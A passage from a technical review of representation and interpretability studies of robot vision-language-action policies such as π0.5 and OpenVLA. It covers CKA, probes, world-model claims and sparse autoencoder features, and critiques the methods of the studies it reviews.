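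This closely resembles the G + H formula for unmixed tokens. If the drawer instruction lowers the score by a fixed amount and the wine instruction raises it, the original goal will lose most comparisons in drawer tasks and win most in wine tasks, whatever the images show. Across all tasks, it will win close to 50 per cent. A probe can easily learn such offsets because the instruction always matches the images in training. The drawer instruction's low contribution does no harm if images of an arm at the drawer make up for it, but the two no longer balance once the instruction is swapped.

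Zhang, Nie and colleagues therefore claim only that the instruction affects the features. They say the score is not a calibrated reward for the named goal. Subtracting each instruction's average offset before comparing the scores would show whether any remaining difference depends on how well the goal matches the scene.

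## Does fine-tuning keep the semantic structure of the pretrained model?

Fine-tuning keeps only part of the pretrained model's semantic structure, and which part depends on the policy. Robot training mainly rearranges the text activations in π0.5 and the image activations in OpenVLA. Several groups have developed training methods that keep a policy's activations close to those of a pretrained model, and the resulting policies usually succeed more often in unfamiliar conditions. But some results in the same papers are hard to explain if ordinary policies generalise poorly because they have lost this structure.

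The studies also use "semantic structure" to mean two things. For some it concerns tasks, and they test whether activations recorded during "open the drawer" are separate from those recorded during "push the plate". For others it concerns objects, such as cups, bottles and knives. A policy could keep one kind of structure and lose the other.

### How to compare two arrangements

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers run n inputs through both networks, stack the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

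CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. It is 0 if no coordinate in X correlates with any coordinate in Y.

Suppose a VLM gives a green apple the activation (3, 1), a red apple (3, −1), a green mug (−3, 1) and a red mug (−3, −1). The first coordinate shows the kind of object and the second its colour. Robot training could change these activations in two ways:

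| Activations after training | What has changed | CKA with the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| (±3, 0) | colour is gone | 0.99 |
| (±0.3, ±1) | the kind of object is ten times fainter | 0.20 |

When the colour signal disappears, XᵀY has a single non-zero entry, 36, so CKA is still 36²/(36.2 × 36) = 0.99, even though the network no longer distinguishes a green mug from a red one. When the signal for object type becomes weaker, CKA falls to 0.20, although a linear probe could still separate apples from mugs perfectly. CKA mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most. The nearest-neighbour results of Kim and colleagues for scenes and phases have the same limitation.

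CKA can also be high by chance when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with 2,048 independent coordinates, it is about 2,048/(2,048 + n), where n is the number of inputs. That is 0.95 for 100 inputs and 0.17 for 10,000. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but measuring it requires a control. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) includes one. Shuffling the rows lowered the CKA between layers 5 and 11 of π0.5's action expert on LIBERO-Goal from 0.79 to 0.02.

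A t-SNE plot is a two-dimensional map of activations. It is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close, even if that distorts larger distances. Clearly separate clusters are good evidence that the groups are also separate in the original space. Overlap is weaker evidence that the groups are mixed there, because the map can lose a distinction that accounts for little of the distance between points.

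In a retrieval test, researchers check whether they can match an activation with the instruction it belongs to. They train two small networks that map activations and instruction embeddings into a common space. For activation a_n and its own instruction t_n, the training penalty is

−log [ exp(s(a_n, t_n)/τ) / Σ_m exp(s(a_n, t_m)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over all instructions in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the penalty separates them. If a_n has a similarity of 0.9 to its own instruction and 0.7 and 0.2 to two others, and τ is 0.1, the fraction is 0.88 and the penalty 0.13. The final score is the share of new cases in which the right match is also the most similar one. It depends on the number of candidates, and the small networks can pick out information that is faint in the original activations.

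### Text changes most in π0.5, images in OpenVLA

Shi and colleagues used CKA to compare the VLM with the VLA after robot pretraining and after task fine-tuning. At each layer, they averaged each checkpoint's image tokens, its text tokens, and both together (the joint average). They compared each of these averages between two checkpoints, then averaged the scores over layers.

In π0.5, the text activations changed much more than the others. In OpenVLA, the text activations changed little, while the image and joint averages changed more. Shi and colleagues infer that robot training turns π0.5's language representations into features for control. However, a low CKA means only that the activations are arranged differently, and doesn't establish what the new arrangement is useful for.

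The changes in OpenVLA's image tokens and joint average are probably the same change, because image tokens make up most of that average. Robot training must have changed how the model processes the images themselves rather than how it relates them to instructions, since the instruction does not affect the image tokens in OpenVLA.

Shi and colleagues kept the wording neutral by turning each instruction into a caption that began "A photo of a robot". Neither policy receives such captions when it controls a robot, and wording can change how a model represents an image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested VLMs on 36 objects that combined six shapes with six colours. The image activations were organised more strongly by whichever attribute, shape or colour, the question asked about. The text can also influence π0.5's image tokens, so they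 may be arranged differently under a neutral caption than under an instruction to fetch the red cup.

Shi and colleagues interpret only relative differences in CKA, because its values depend on the dataset, the averaging method and the checkpoints compared. They also had no random or shuffled baseline. A bigger limitation for the question of semantic structure is that they measured the changes between checkpoints on LIBERO, which shows a small set of household objects. High CKA on these scenes would not show whether the model still represents giraffes and zebras as similar.

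They did use varied photographs, from the COCO dataset, in a separate comparison of image and text activations within a single checkpoint. In π0.5, the similarity between the two fluctuated from layer to layer and changed with training. In OpenVLA, it was smoother but often weaker in the middle layers. This similarity measures whether images and captions are arranged alike, but it could stay just as high if both lost the same categories.

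### When imitation overwrites the text activations

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change in text activations than Shi and colleagues found in OpenVLA. Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM that combines the 0.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 with the same two vision encoders as OpenVLA. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations for 10,000 steps with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The CKA similarity between its text activations and those of the original VLM fell with depth and reached 0.34 at the last of the 24 layers.

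Their method, Anchor-Align, adds two terms to the imitation loss. The anchoring term is the mean squared difference between the activations of the policy, H^S, and those of a frozen copy of the VLM, H^A, averaged over all D layers, N image and text tokens, and d coordinates:

L_anchor = (1/D) Σ_u (1/Nd) Σ_i Σ_j (H^S_u[i, j] − H^A_u[i, j])².

The alignment term trains the policy to name the direction the demonstrator moved the arm, using one of six words such as "left" or "up". Text CKA was 0.91 with both terms and averaged 0.95 across layers with anchoring alone. High CKA was expected because the anchoring term directly penalises any departure from the VLM's activations.

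The result for standard imitation seems to contradict the finding that OpenVLA's text activations survive. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Shi and colleagues, OpenVLA | Dalal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion |
| Training after the VLM | robot pretraining, then task fine-tuning | task fine-tuning only |
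| Form of the actions | tokens from the language model | continuous values from a separate action head |
| Text compared | neutral captions, averaged over text tokens | text-token activations |
| CKA reported | mean over layers | value at the last layer |

A reader who looks only at the last row could miss a large change in some layers. For example, if CKA were 1 in the first 16 layers of a 24-layer model and then fell in equal steps to 0.34 at the last layer, the mean would still be 0.88.

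The form of the actions may also matter. OpenVLA produces actions through the language model's own output layer, so its last layers must remain suitable for predicting tokens, which a separate action head does not require. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* offers some support for this, finding that the activations of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions, diverge mainly in the final third of the layers. Four OpenVLA-OFT models trained on different LIBERO suites differed much less from one another, with similarities of at least 0.973 at the last layer. However, these are cosine similarities between activations averaged over 30 to 50 images, which removes the differences between images. The comparison therefore shows which layers changed, but not whether the images' activations kept their arrangement relative to one another.

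Dalal and colleagues also tested visual knowledge directly with GQA, a set of questions about objects in photographs, their attributes and their positions. The model lost 94 per cent of its original accuracy within 10,000 steps of standard imitation training, but retained about 65 per cent with Anchor-Align. It may have lost the visual knowledge itself, or it may have lost the ability to answer in words. Shi and colleagues warn about this ambiguity, and a collapse concentrated in the output layers fits either explanation.

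### Matching activations with tasks in π0

In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked π0 through 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on LIBERO. Every 5,000 steps, they trained new retrieval networks on 32 tasks and tested them on 8 others. They took the instruction embeddings from a separate, frozen model because π0's language processing also changes during fine-tuning.

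Retrieval was correct in 62.74 per cent of cases before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning it dropped sharply, partly recovered and then dropped again, while success on LIBERO rose almost throughout. Xu and colleagues do not give a chance level, but if the candidates were the eight test instructions, guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

Fine-tuning started from a π0 that had already been through robot pretraining, so the curve does not show what structure the original VLM had or lost. The activations probably come from the action expert, which Physical Intelligence added for robot control, rather than from the inherited backbone. Xu and colleagues averaged the tokens at the action positions of layer 10, and these have 1,024 coordinates, whereas PaliGemma's language model uses 2,048. If the expert encoded task structure before fine-tuning, it must have learned it during robot pretraining,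 perhaps by drawing on the backbone.

A t-SNE plot in the same paper shows activations from LIBERO-Goal in separate task clusters before fine-tuning and mixed afterwards. Yet the fine-tuned π0 succeeded in 90.8 per cent of its attempts on that suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. The policy must therefore still represent the difference between the tasks somewhere, even though the plot does not show it.

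Xu and colleagues link retrieval to generalisation through LIBERO-Pro, the benchmark with altered scenes. Success there first rose and then fell during fine-tuning, much as retrieval did. Across the six fine-tuned checkpoints, the rank correlation was 0.943. For six items, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (6 × 35),

where d is the difference between a checkpoint's rank in retrieval and its rank in success. A single pair of neighbouring ranks in the wrong order gives Σd² = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. The two rankings therefore agree except for one such pair.

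If all 720 possible orders were equally likely, only 6 of them, or 0.8 per cent, would give a correlation this high (at least 0.943). But the six checkpoints come from one training run, so they are not independent, and any two quantities that rise and then fall will tend to correlate. Six values can be ordered in 32 ways that rise to a single peak and then fall, including those with the peak at either end. Two of these orders picked at random have a correlation of at least 0.943 one time in eight. If a policy first learns its tasks and then overfits, its LIBERO-Pro success would rise and then fall even if retrieval had no effect on it.

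The correlation also omits the starting checkpoint, which had the highest retrieval score but had not yet learned to act on LIBERO. If its success rate was the lowest, as seems likely, including it would reduce ρ to 0.21. That would not be a fair test of the link between retrieval and success, but the checkpoint shows that good retrieval alone is not enough for success.

Within the final checkpoint, successful rollouts matched their instructions better than failed ones. This could be because some tasks are harder both to perform and to match to their instructions. Failed robots also tend to end up in scenes that look unlike the demonstrations, which could lower the match after the failure begins. Comparing attempts at the same task, using only the frames before anything went wrong, would control for both effects.

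A policy can develop semantic structure during its own training, without inheriting it from a pretrained model. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained an agent in BabyAI, a simple grid world, to follow 108 instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The language part of its network had no pretraining, so its instruction embeddings came entirely from learning to act. They resembled those of several large language models, with a nearest-neighbour score (precision@15) of 0.70 to 0.73, compared with about 0.14 for random matching. The instructions combine a few verbs, colours and objects, which probably makes it easier for different networks to arrange them similarly.

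### Object categories before and after robot training

A policy can distinguish "put the bowl on the plate" from "open the drawer" without representing bowls as similar to cups. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing object categories in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. They showed OpenVLA and Prismatic, the VLM it was fine-tuned from, COCO photographs of cups, bottles and knives. For each photograph, they asked "Do you see" followed by the object's name, and they made t-SNE plots of the activations for that name. Prismatic's activations formed three separate clusters, while OpenVLA's overlapped.

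The overlap is surprising, because the name identifies the category and a word's identity can persist from layer to layer. A linear probe could probably still tell the words apart in OpenVLA, but the plot suggests that other differences, perhaps between the photographs, had become larger than the differences between words. Three categories are too few to show whether related categories lie closer together than unrelated ones.

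Kachaev and colleagues also found that OpenVLA's attention often spread to the background or to the wrong object. They contrast this with Qwen2.5-VL's clear attention maps, but OpenVLA was not built from that model, so the difference may not come from robot training. However, Shi and colleagues measured attention from OpenVLA's action tokens on LIBERO-10 and found that the most attended image patch lay on the robot or a task object 96 per cent of the time.

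In their third test, VL-Think, the robot must put a carrot on the board that shows the named concept. Losses are larger in some areas than in others. The scores below are success rates, and the last column is for an OpenVLA trained with their own repair method.

| Concept on the board | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with visual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
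| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Arrow direction | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Weather icon | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Prismatic only had to report whether the board was visible and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. OpenVLA had to recognise the sign and then move towards it, and this extra step could explain part of its drop. The equal scores for colour suggest that the step has little effect. Random placement among three boards would succeed about a third of the time, and OpenVLA does no better than that on five of the eight concepts. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA lost concepts that are absent from robot data, and kept colour because it is useful for control and implicitly present in those data.

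Kachaev and colleagues found a much smaller loss in another experiment, in which they trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 ImageNet categories from OpenVLA's activations. The classifier was right 79.88 per cent of the time before task fine-tuning and 77.48 per cent afterwards, so fine-tuning preserved most of the category information in the robot-pretrained model. The experiment cannot show how much was lost during robot pretraining, because it has no score for Prismatic.

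None of these studies compares the same network before and after robot training to see whether related categories stay close together. Researchers could test this with photographs of, say, 50 kinds of object that never occur in the robot data. They would average the activations for each kind, compute the 1,225 distances between pairs of kinds, and correlate these distances across the three checkpoints. Training a second copy of the VLM on captions for equally long would show how much of any change comes from further training in general.

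### What the repair methods show about generalisation

All three repair methods add a term to the imitation loss, but each pulls the policy towards a different target. Dalal and colleagues use the policy's own VLM as the target. Xu and colleagues pull the action tokens towards instruction embeddings from EgoHOD, an encoder trained on first-person videos of hands handling objects. Kachaev and colleagues pull the image activations towards C-RADIOv3, a strong vision encoder that is not part of OpenVLA.

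| Repair method and policy | Test | Success with standard fine-tuning | Success with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-Align, 0.5-billion-parameter VLM | LIBERO-Pro | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| | LIBERO-Plus (changed cameras, lighting, wording and layouts) | 85.1% | 90.3% |
| Semantic anchoring, π0 | LIBERO | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| | LIBERO-Pro | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| | real robot, unfamiliar conditions | 49.5% | 71.0% |
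| Semantic anchoring, GR00T N1.6 | SimplerEnv, a simulation of real-robot tasks | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Visual alignment, OpenVLA | new objects and instructions | 53% | 61% |
| | new textures and image noise | 66% | 72% |
| | new positions and poses | 33% | 39% |

The best evidence that preservation helps is that anchoring alone raised success on LIBERO-Pro from 61.0 to 68.1 per cent. Anchoring uses the original VLM as its target, so it gives the policy no outside knowledge. A real-robot test of the full method, Anchor-Align, also supports preservation. Dalal and colleagues trained policies to pick up a green mug and then asked for a pink one. The standard policy took the green mug in 90 per cent of 20 trials. Anchor-Align took the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40 per cent of trials.

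The same paper also shows that preserving the activations is not sufficient for task success. A policy with a completely frozen backbone keeps the VLM's structure by definition, but it succeeded in only 43.1 per cent of LIBERO-Pro trials. Standard imitation, which had a text CKA of 0.34, succeeded in 61.0 per cent.

Dalal and colleagues combined knowledge insulation, which keeps the action head's errors out of the backbone as in π0.6, with training on questions about web images. They report that the co-trained policy, much like the frozen one, preserved the text activations but gained little information about actions. It scored 48.5 per cent on LIBERO-Pro. They used their own version of knowledge insulation on a small model with a short fine-tuning run, so the result is weak evidence about its effect in large-scale robot pretraining. In their comparison on the standard LIBERO suites, a π0.5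 trained with knowledge insulation scored between 85.8 and 97.2 per cent.

Simply limiting how far the weights could move did not help much either. Dalal and colleagues tried a lower LoRA rank, a lower learning rate, and blending the trained weights with the original ones. These policies probably all stayed closer to the VLM than the standard policy did, but they scored between 55.8 and 61.8 per cent on LIBERO-Pro. Penalizing the size of the LoRA weights gave 62.4 per cent. MAPS, a published method that holds the vision layers closer to the original than the other layers, reached 64.9 per cent.

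One control in particular casts doubt on the idea that preserved structure explains the gains. Dalal and colleagues kept the anchoring term but trained the policy on the wrong direction words, such as "right" for a forward movement. Success fell from 68.1 per cent with anchoring alone to 61.4 per cent, almost the same as standard imitation. If anchoring still preserved the activations, this did not protect the policy from the misleading words. Measuring CKA in this control would show whether the activations were preserved.

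The gains from the other two methods may have little to do with keeping inherited structure. Xu and colleagues froze the VLM in GR00T N1.6, so training could not erase its structure, yet their method still raised success by 5.6 points. It probably worked by giving the action head clearer information about the task. Kachaev and colleagues tried several target encoders, including SigLIP and DINOv2, the two that OpenVLA is built on. SigLIP brought almost no improvement over standard fine-tuning (54, 65 and 35 per cent on the three groups of tests). DINOv2 did somewhat better, and C-RADIOv3 did best. The improvement therefore seems to come more from learning from a better encoder than from keeping what the policy already had. The aligned OpenVLA generalised better but remained near chance on traffic signs, arrows and weather icons, so it did not recover most of the concepts it had lost.

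The gains are also not concentrated where semantic structure should matter most. Visual alignment helped about as much with new textures and positions as with new objects and instructions. On Xu and colleagues' real robot, success at moving fruit rose from 75.0 to 92.5 per cent under familiar conditions. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions narrowed only from 25.5 to 21.5 points, so most of the improvement was common to both. More than half of Anchor-Align's gain on LIBERO-Pro comes from scenes in which familiar objects have swapped places, where success rose from 2.3 to 22.6 per cent. Success in those scenes requires a policy to locate objects, but not to represent a bowl as more similar to a cup than to a stove.

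Anchoring policies to altered copies of the VLM would test the causal claim more directly. Researchers could remove the distinction between fruit and crockery from one copy, and remove a distinction with equal variance but no relevance to the tasks from a second copy. They would then train one policy anchored to each copy. If only the policy anchored to the first copy became worse at fetching unfamiliar fruit, the loss of category structure would be the likely cause.

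## Which objects, relations and motions can still be decoded?

Similarity scores compare whole sets of activations, so they don't identify which facts a probe can still read. In fine-tuned policies, the evidence is strongest for facts that matter for the next movement, such as whether the gripper holds the object and where it should go next. The evidence on spatial relations between objects is weaker than the reported accuracies suggest, and there is little evidence on kinds of objects.

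### Yes-or-no facts in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues ran an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial until it had completed each of the ten tasks five times. At every step, the simulator checked 224 facts about objects, such as whether a bowl is on the plate, inside a drawer or to the left of something else. It also checked 12 facts about the action: which object the gripper holds and which object it should move towards.

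The table shows how such labels change as the robot moves a bowl from the table to the plate. It adapts an episode in which Lu and colleagues labeled four moments. The ten-second timing and the rows for 3 and 9 seconds are illustrative.

| Time | Event | Bowl on table? | Gripper holds bowl? | Bowl on plate? | Should move towards | Remaining fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | start | yes | no | no | bowl | 1.0 |
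| 3 s | open gripper above the bowl | yes | no | no | bowl | 0.7 |
| 4 s | gripper closes | yes | yes | no | plate | 0.6 |
| 5 s | bowl leaves the table | no | yes | no | plate | 0.5 |
| 8 s | bowl touches the plate | no | yes | yes | nothing | 0.2 |
| 9 s | gripper opens | no | no | yes | nothing | 0.1 |

OpenVLA's language model has 33 layers if the input embeddings count as layer 0. For each layer, Lu and colleagues fitted one probe for the object facts and one for the action facts, both of the form

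ŷ = σ(Wh + b),

where h is the layer's activation (4,096 numbers) and σ is the sigmoid. W has one row per fact, so every fact has its own linear readout. The split was by episode, so the training and test sets could share tasks.

Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object facts and action facts, and was clearly lower only at layer 0. Lu and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, in which object facts would be clearest in early layers and action facts in later ones, where the model has combined the images with the instruction.

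### How well guessing would do

Lu and colleagues removed facts that were true in less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the training frames, but they did not balance the rest. If a fact is true in a share p of the frames, always guessing its more common value gives an accuracy of max(p, 1 − p). A fact that is true in 2 per cent of frames stayed in, and answering "false" every time would be 98 per cent accurate.

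The timing in the table above gives rough figures for typical facts, if all ten tasks take equally long:

| Fact | When it is true | Share of frames | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl inside the top drawer | in one task, for the first 5 s | 5% | 95% |
| Bowl on the plate | in every task, for the last 2 s | 20% | 80% |
| Should move towards the bowl | in every task, for the first 4 s | 40% | 60% |
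| Gripper holds the bowl | in every task, from 4 s to 9 s | 50% | 50% |

Lu and colleagues averaged accuracy over all facts of the same type. Suppose ten left-of facts passed the filter, nine of them true in 5 per cent of frames and one in half of them. Always guessing each fact's more common value would average (9 × 95 + 50)/10 = 90.5 per cent. An accuracy of just over 0.90 for a spatial relation may therefore be no better than guessing. The same accuracy is much more informative for the grip and the next target, where guessing does far worse. Averaging the accuracy on true frames with the accuracy on false frames would fix this, because a constant guess would then score 50 per cent for every fact.

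The low score at layer 0 may show how well guessing does. If h came from the last token of the prompt, it would be the same vector in every frame at that layer, because that token has not yet received any information from the image. The probe could then learn only each fact's usual value. Lu and colleagues instead suggest that the score is low because the layer encodes only low-level features.

A probe can beat guessing without decoding a relation between two objects. Apart from the two black bowls, every object stands in the same place in all ten tasks, so knowing the task and whether the robot has picked up the bowl yet would be enough to fill in most of the object facts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variety made probing easier and may have hidden differences between layers. They also excluded all on-table facts on the grounds that these never changed, but the bowl's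 on-table label does change in their own example.

*STAGE* (2026), a diagnostic study of embodied agents, includes a control for how much a probe relies on the image. Its instructions identify the target by a relation and never name it. A probe given the image and the relation found the target in all 180 test pairs. With the language alone it succeeded in 59.4 per cent, and with shuffled images in 65.6 per cent. The image clearly contributed, but the probe could find more than half of the targets without it.

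### What the facts add to a progress number

The facts in the table describe what the robot has done and what it still has to do, which a remaining fraction of 0.5 does not. Unlike the remaining fraction, they also apply to attempts that fail. If the bowl slips at 6 seconds and lands on the table, "bowl on table" becomes true again, "gripper holds bowl" becomes false, and the next target is the bowl.

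Unlike a single progress number, facts name the objects involved, so a program can compare them with the instruction and detect that the wrong bowl is on the plate. Lu and colleagues pass their probes' outputs to DIARC, a cognitive architecture that reasons with explicit rules. DIARC can detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and inside the drawer.

However, the facts don't capture movement within a stage. None of them changes between 5 and 8 seconds, while the remaining fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

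A progress probe may be doing little more than adding up facts of this kind. Let a be 1 while the robot should move towards the bowl, let b be 1 while it should move towards the plate, and let both be 0 otherwise. The formula

prediction = 0.1 + 0.7a + 0.3b

gives 0.8 for the first four seconds, 0.4 for the next four and 0.1 for the last two. Its R² on this trajectory is 1 − (0.4³ + 0.4³ + 0.2³) = 0.86. That is slightly higher than the 0.83 that Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe reached on π0.5's successful rollouts, although real attempts vary in timing, which would lower the formula's score. A probe can therefore look like a good progress meter when all it distinguishes is three stages. Their R² of 0.95 on demonstrations requires finer detail, which the arm's position could supply.

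### Does OpenVLA predict how the scene will change?

Lu and colleagues' object facts describe the present. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether the activations also contain information about the future. They averaged OpenVLA's image embeddings at each step into one vector e_t, and trained probes on the activations at step t to predict the change over the next K steps:

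Δe = e_(t+K) − e_t.

The prediction target was the change from e_t to e_(t+1), because the two are so similar that copying e_t would look like a good forecast. The data were 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each of four suites. The table gives the R² of the best probe on test data.

| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
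| LIBERO-Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Subtracting the present does not remove the problem entirely, because Δe contains −e_t, which a probe can predict without any knowledge of the future. Suppose each coordinate varies equally at both times, with a correlation of ρ between them. The best linear prediction from e_t then has

R² = (1 − ρ)/2.

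R² is 0.1 if the two scenes are still similar (ρ = 0.8) and 0.5 if they have nothing in common. It would therefore rise with K even if a probe used only the present scene and the average one.

As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on e_t. The best activation probe beat the best embedding probe for every suite and every K. The comparison slightly favours the activations, because there were four layers to choose from and some activation probes also received the embeddings. Those combined probes produced 12 of the 16 scores in the table.

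Averaging also puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the mean of the raw image embeddings loses much of the information about where things are. Inside the network, attention can compute that the gripper is close to the bowl before the averaging, and the mean can then retain that information. The gap could therefore come from a better description of the present scene, from information about the next action, or from both.

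Molinari and colleagues call what they found a world model. In reinforcement learning, that usually means a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, which lets a planner compare the results of different actions. Their probe does not take an action as input, so it learns what usually happens next when a robot behaves as it did in the recordings, for example that an open gripper above a bowl will descend. The theorem in the paper likewise assumes a fixed policy. Showing that OpenVLA encodes the consequences of actions would require having the arm do two different things from the same starting scene and finding that the activations predict both outcomes.

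The probe's prediction probably cannot depend on the instruction, because the averages appear to cover only image patches, which in OpenVLA cannot receive information from it. In LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share a scene, the probe would then have to make the same initial prediction for opening the drawer as for moving the bowl.

Activations had little advantage over embeddings in an early OpenVLA checkpoint, and a smaller advantage in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the robot-pretrained model. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the world model comes from broad pretraining. Another possibility is that fine-tuning removes scene details that do not affect the robot's actions, while the target Δe still includes them.

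### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can only find what the experimenter has labeled, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to split activations into components. The method assumes superposition, meaning that a network encodes more quantities than it has coordinates. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that each coordinate then mixes parts of many quantities, and that one quantity, such as the gripper action, is spread over several coordinates.

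In its simplest form, an SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc h) and ĥ = W_dec z.

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to 0. Training adjusts both matrices to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the activation h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in z measures how active that feature is.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and there are three features: "gripper closed" with direction (1, 0), "bowl in view" with (0, 1), and "arm above plate" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written as a mix of the first two directions or as twice the third. If k, the limit on active features, is 1, only "arm above plate" reconstructs it without error. This limit favours the simpler description and assumes that few things are relevant at any one moment. A person has to work out what each feature means by looking at the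 frames in which it is active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a policy's activations with little error and still lose information the policy needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) replaced OpenVLA's layer-16 activations with SAE reconstructions that explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, and the policy's success rate on LIBERO fell from 68 per cent to 0. The same treatment hardly affected π0.5's performance.

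### Features for motions and stages

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They averaged all tokens at each step and used 2,048 features for each backbone layer, with 100 active at a time. Larger dictionaries mainly produced features that were never active. π0.5's backbone activations also have 2,048 coordinates, and OpenVLA's have 4,096. If these networks encode more quantities than they have coordinates, some of the features must still mix several quantities.

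Swann and colleagues inspected 20 random features from each of six layers and matched 95 of the 120 to a recognisable event or visual state. The share was highest, 18 out of 20, at layer 5 of the π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO. With only 20 features sampled, the true share at that layer could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

The clearest features concern stages of manipulation:

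| Feature in π0.5 | Data | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | LIBERO | the gripper is above the target before a grasp |
| 1129 | LIBERO | at each grasp and each placement |
| 1902 | LIBERO | while the arm carries an object, more strongly towards the goal |
| 445 | LIBERO | near the goal, mostly for the last object |
| 158 | DROID | at changes of stage, 16 times in an episode with eight bottles |
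| 586 | DROID | during pinch grasps of thin objects, at half strength for wider ones |

Two of these features resemble progress signals. Feature 1902 measures progress through a single carrying movement. Feature 445 is closer to a measure of progress on the whole task, since it responds more strongly to the second object than to the first in two-object tasks. The current image is enough to explain this difference, because it shows the first object already in place.

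*Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates features that describe the current stage from features that indicate what will happen later. Most features in the table seem to describe the current stage. Feature 128 is active before a grasp, but it could just be responding to an object in the middle of the wrist camera's image.

### How many features are general?

To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues labeled 15 as general and 15 as memorised, and fitted a formula to these examples. For LIBERO it is

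P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52m − 0.36r).

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active. The other quantities are averages over those episodes: o is how often the feature switches on, m is its peak strength, and r is how long it stays on, as a share of the episode. Features with P above 0.5 count as general.

| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
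|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues read these numbers as evidence that the policies mostly memorise their demonstrations, and that more varied data produce more general features. But the formula is very unlikely to classify some features that matter for task progress as general. If a feature switches on exactly once in every episode, then o = c = 1 and, leaving out the last two terms, P is σ(−0.51) = 0.38. A signal that the task is almost finished would behave this way and would count as memorised unless its peaks were unusually strong. Swann and colleagues describe a similar feature that is active only in the first 20 steps, across 73 per cent of LIBERO episodes, and probably encodes the arm's home position. Its P is 0.27.

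DROID and LIBERO use different formulas for P, which makes the comparison between datasets unreliable. For example, a feature that switches on once in half of the episodes, peaks at 0.1 and lasts a tenth of the episode has a P of 0.20 under the LIBERO formula and 0.52 under the DROID formula. This difference alone could explain some of the increase in general features.

"Memorised" may not be the right word for the OpenVLA features. Swann and colleagues say that they analysed the model on the data it was fine-tuned on, but the checkpoint they name was fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, and the episodes come from LIBERO-Goal. If they used that checkpoint, its fine-tuning did not include these episodes, yet 99.6 per cent of its features count as memorised. The label would then mean only that a feature responds to a narrow range of scenes. The SAE could also produce such features because it has 2,048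 features, more than one for each of the 1,693 LIBERO episodes.

Swann and colleagues also trained an SAE on a SigLIP model with no robot training. In the episode they show, the SAE's features did not switch on and off with events such as grasps, and they conclude that the features they found in π0.5 emerged during robot fine-tuning. However, layer 5 of π0.5 also differs from SigLIP in its language-model layers and VLM training. An SAE on layer 5 of the original PaliGemma would be a fairer comparison.

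### Objects, words and the categories of a VLM

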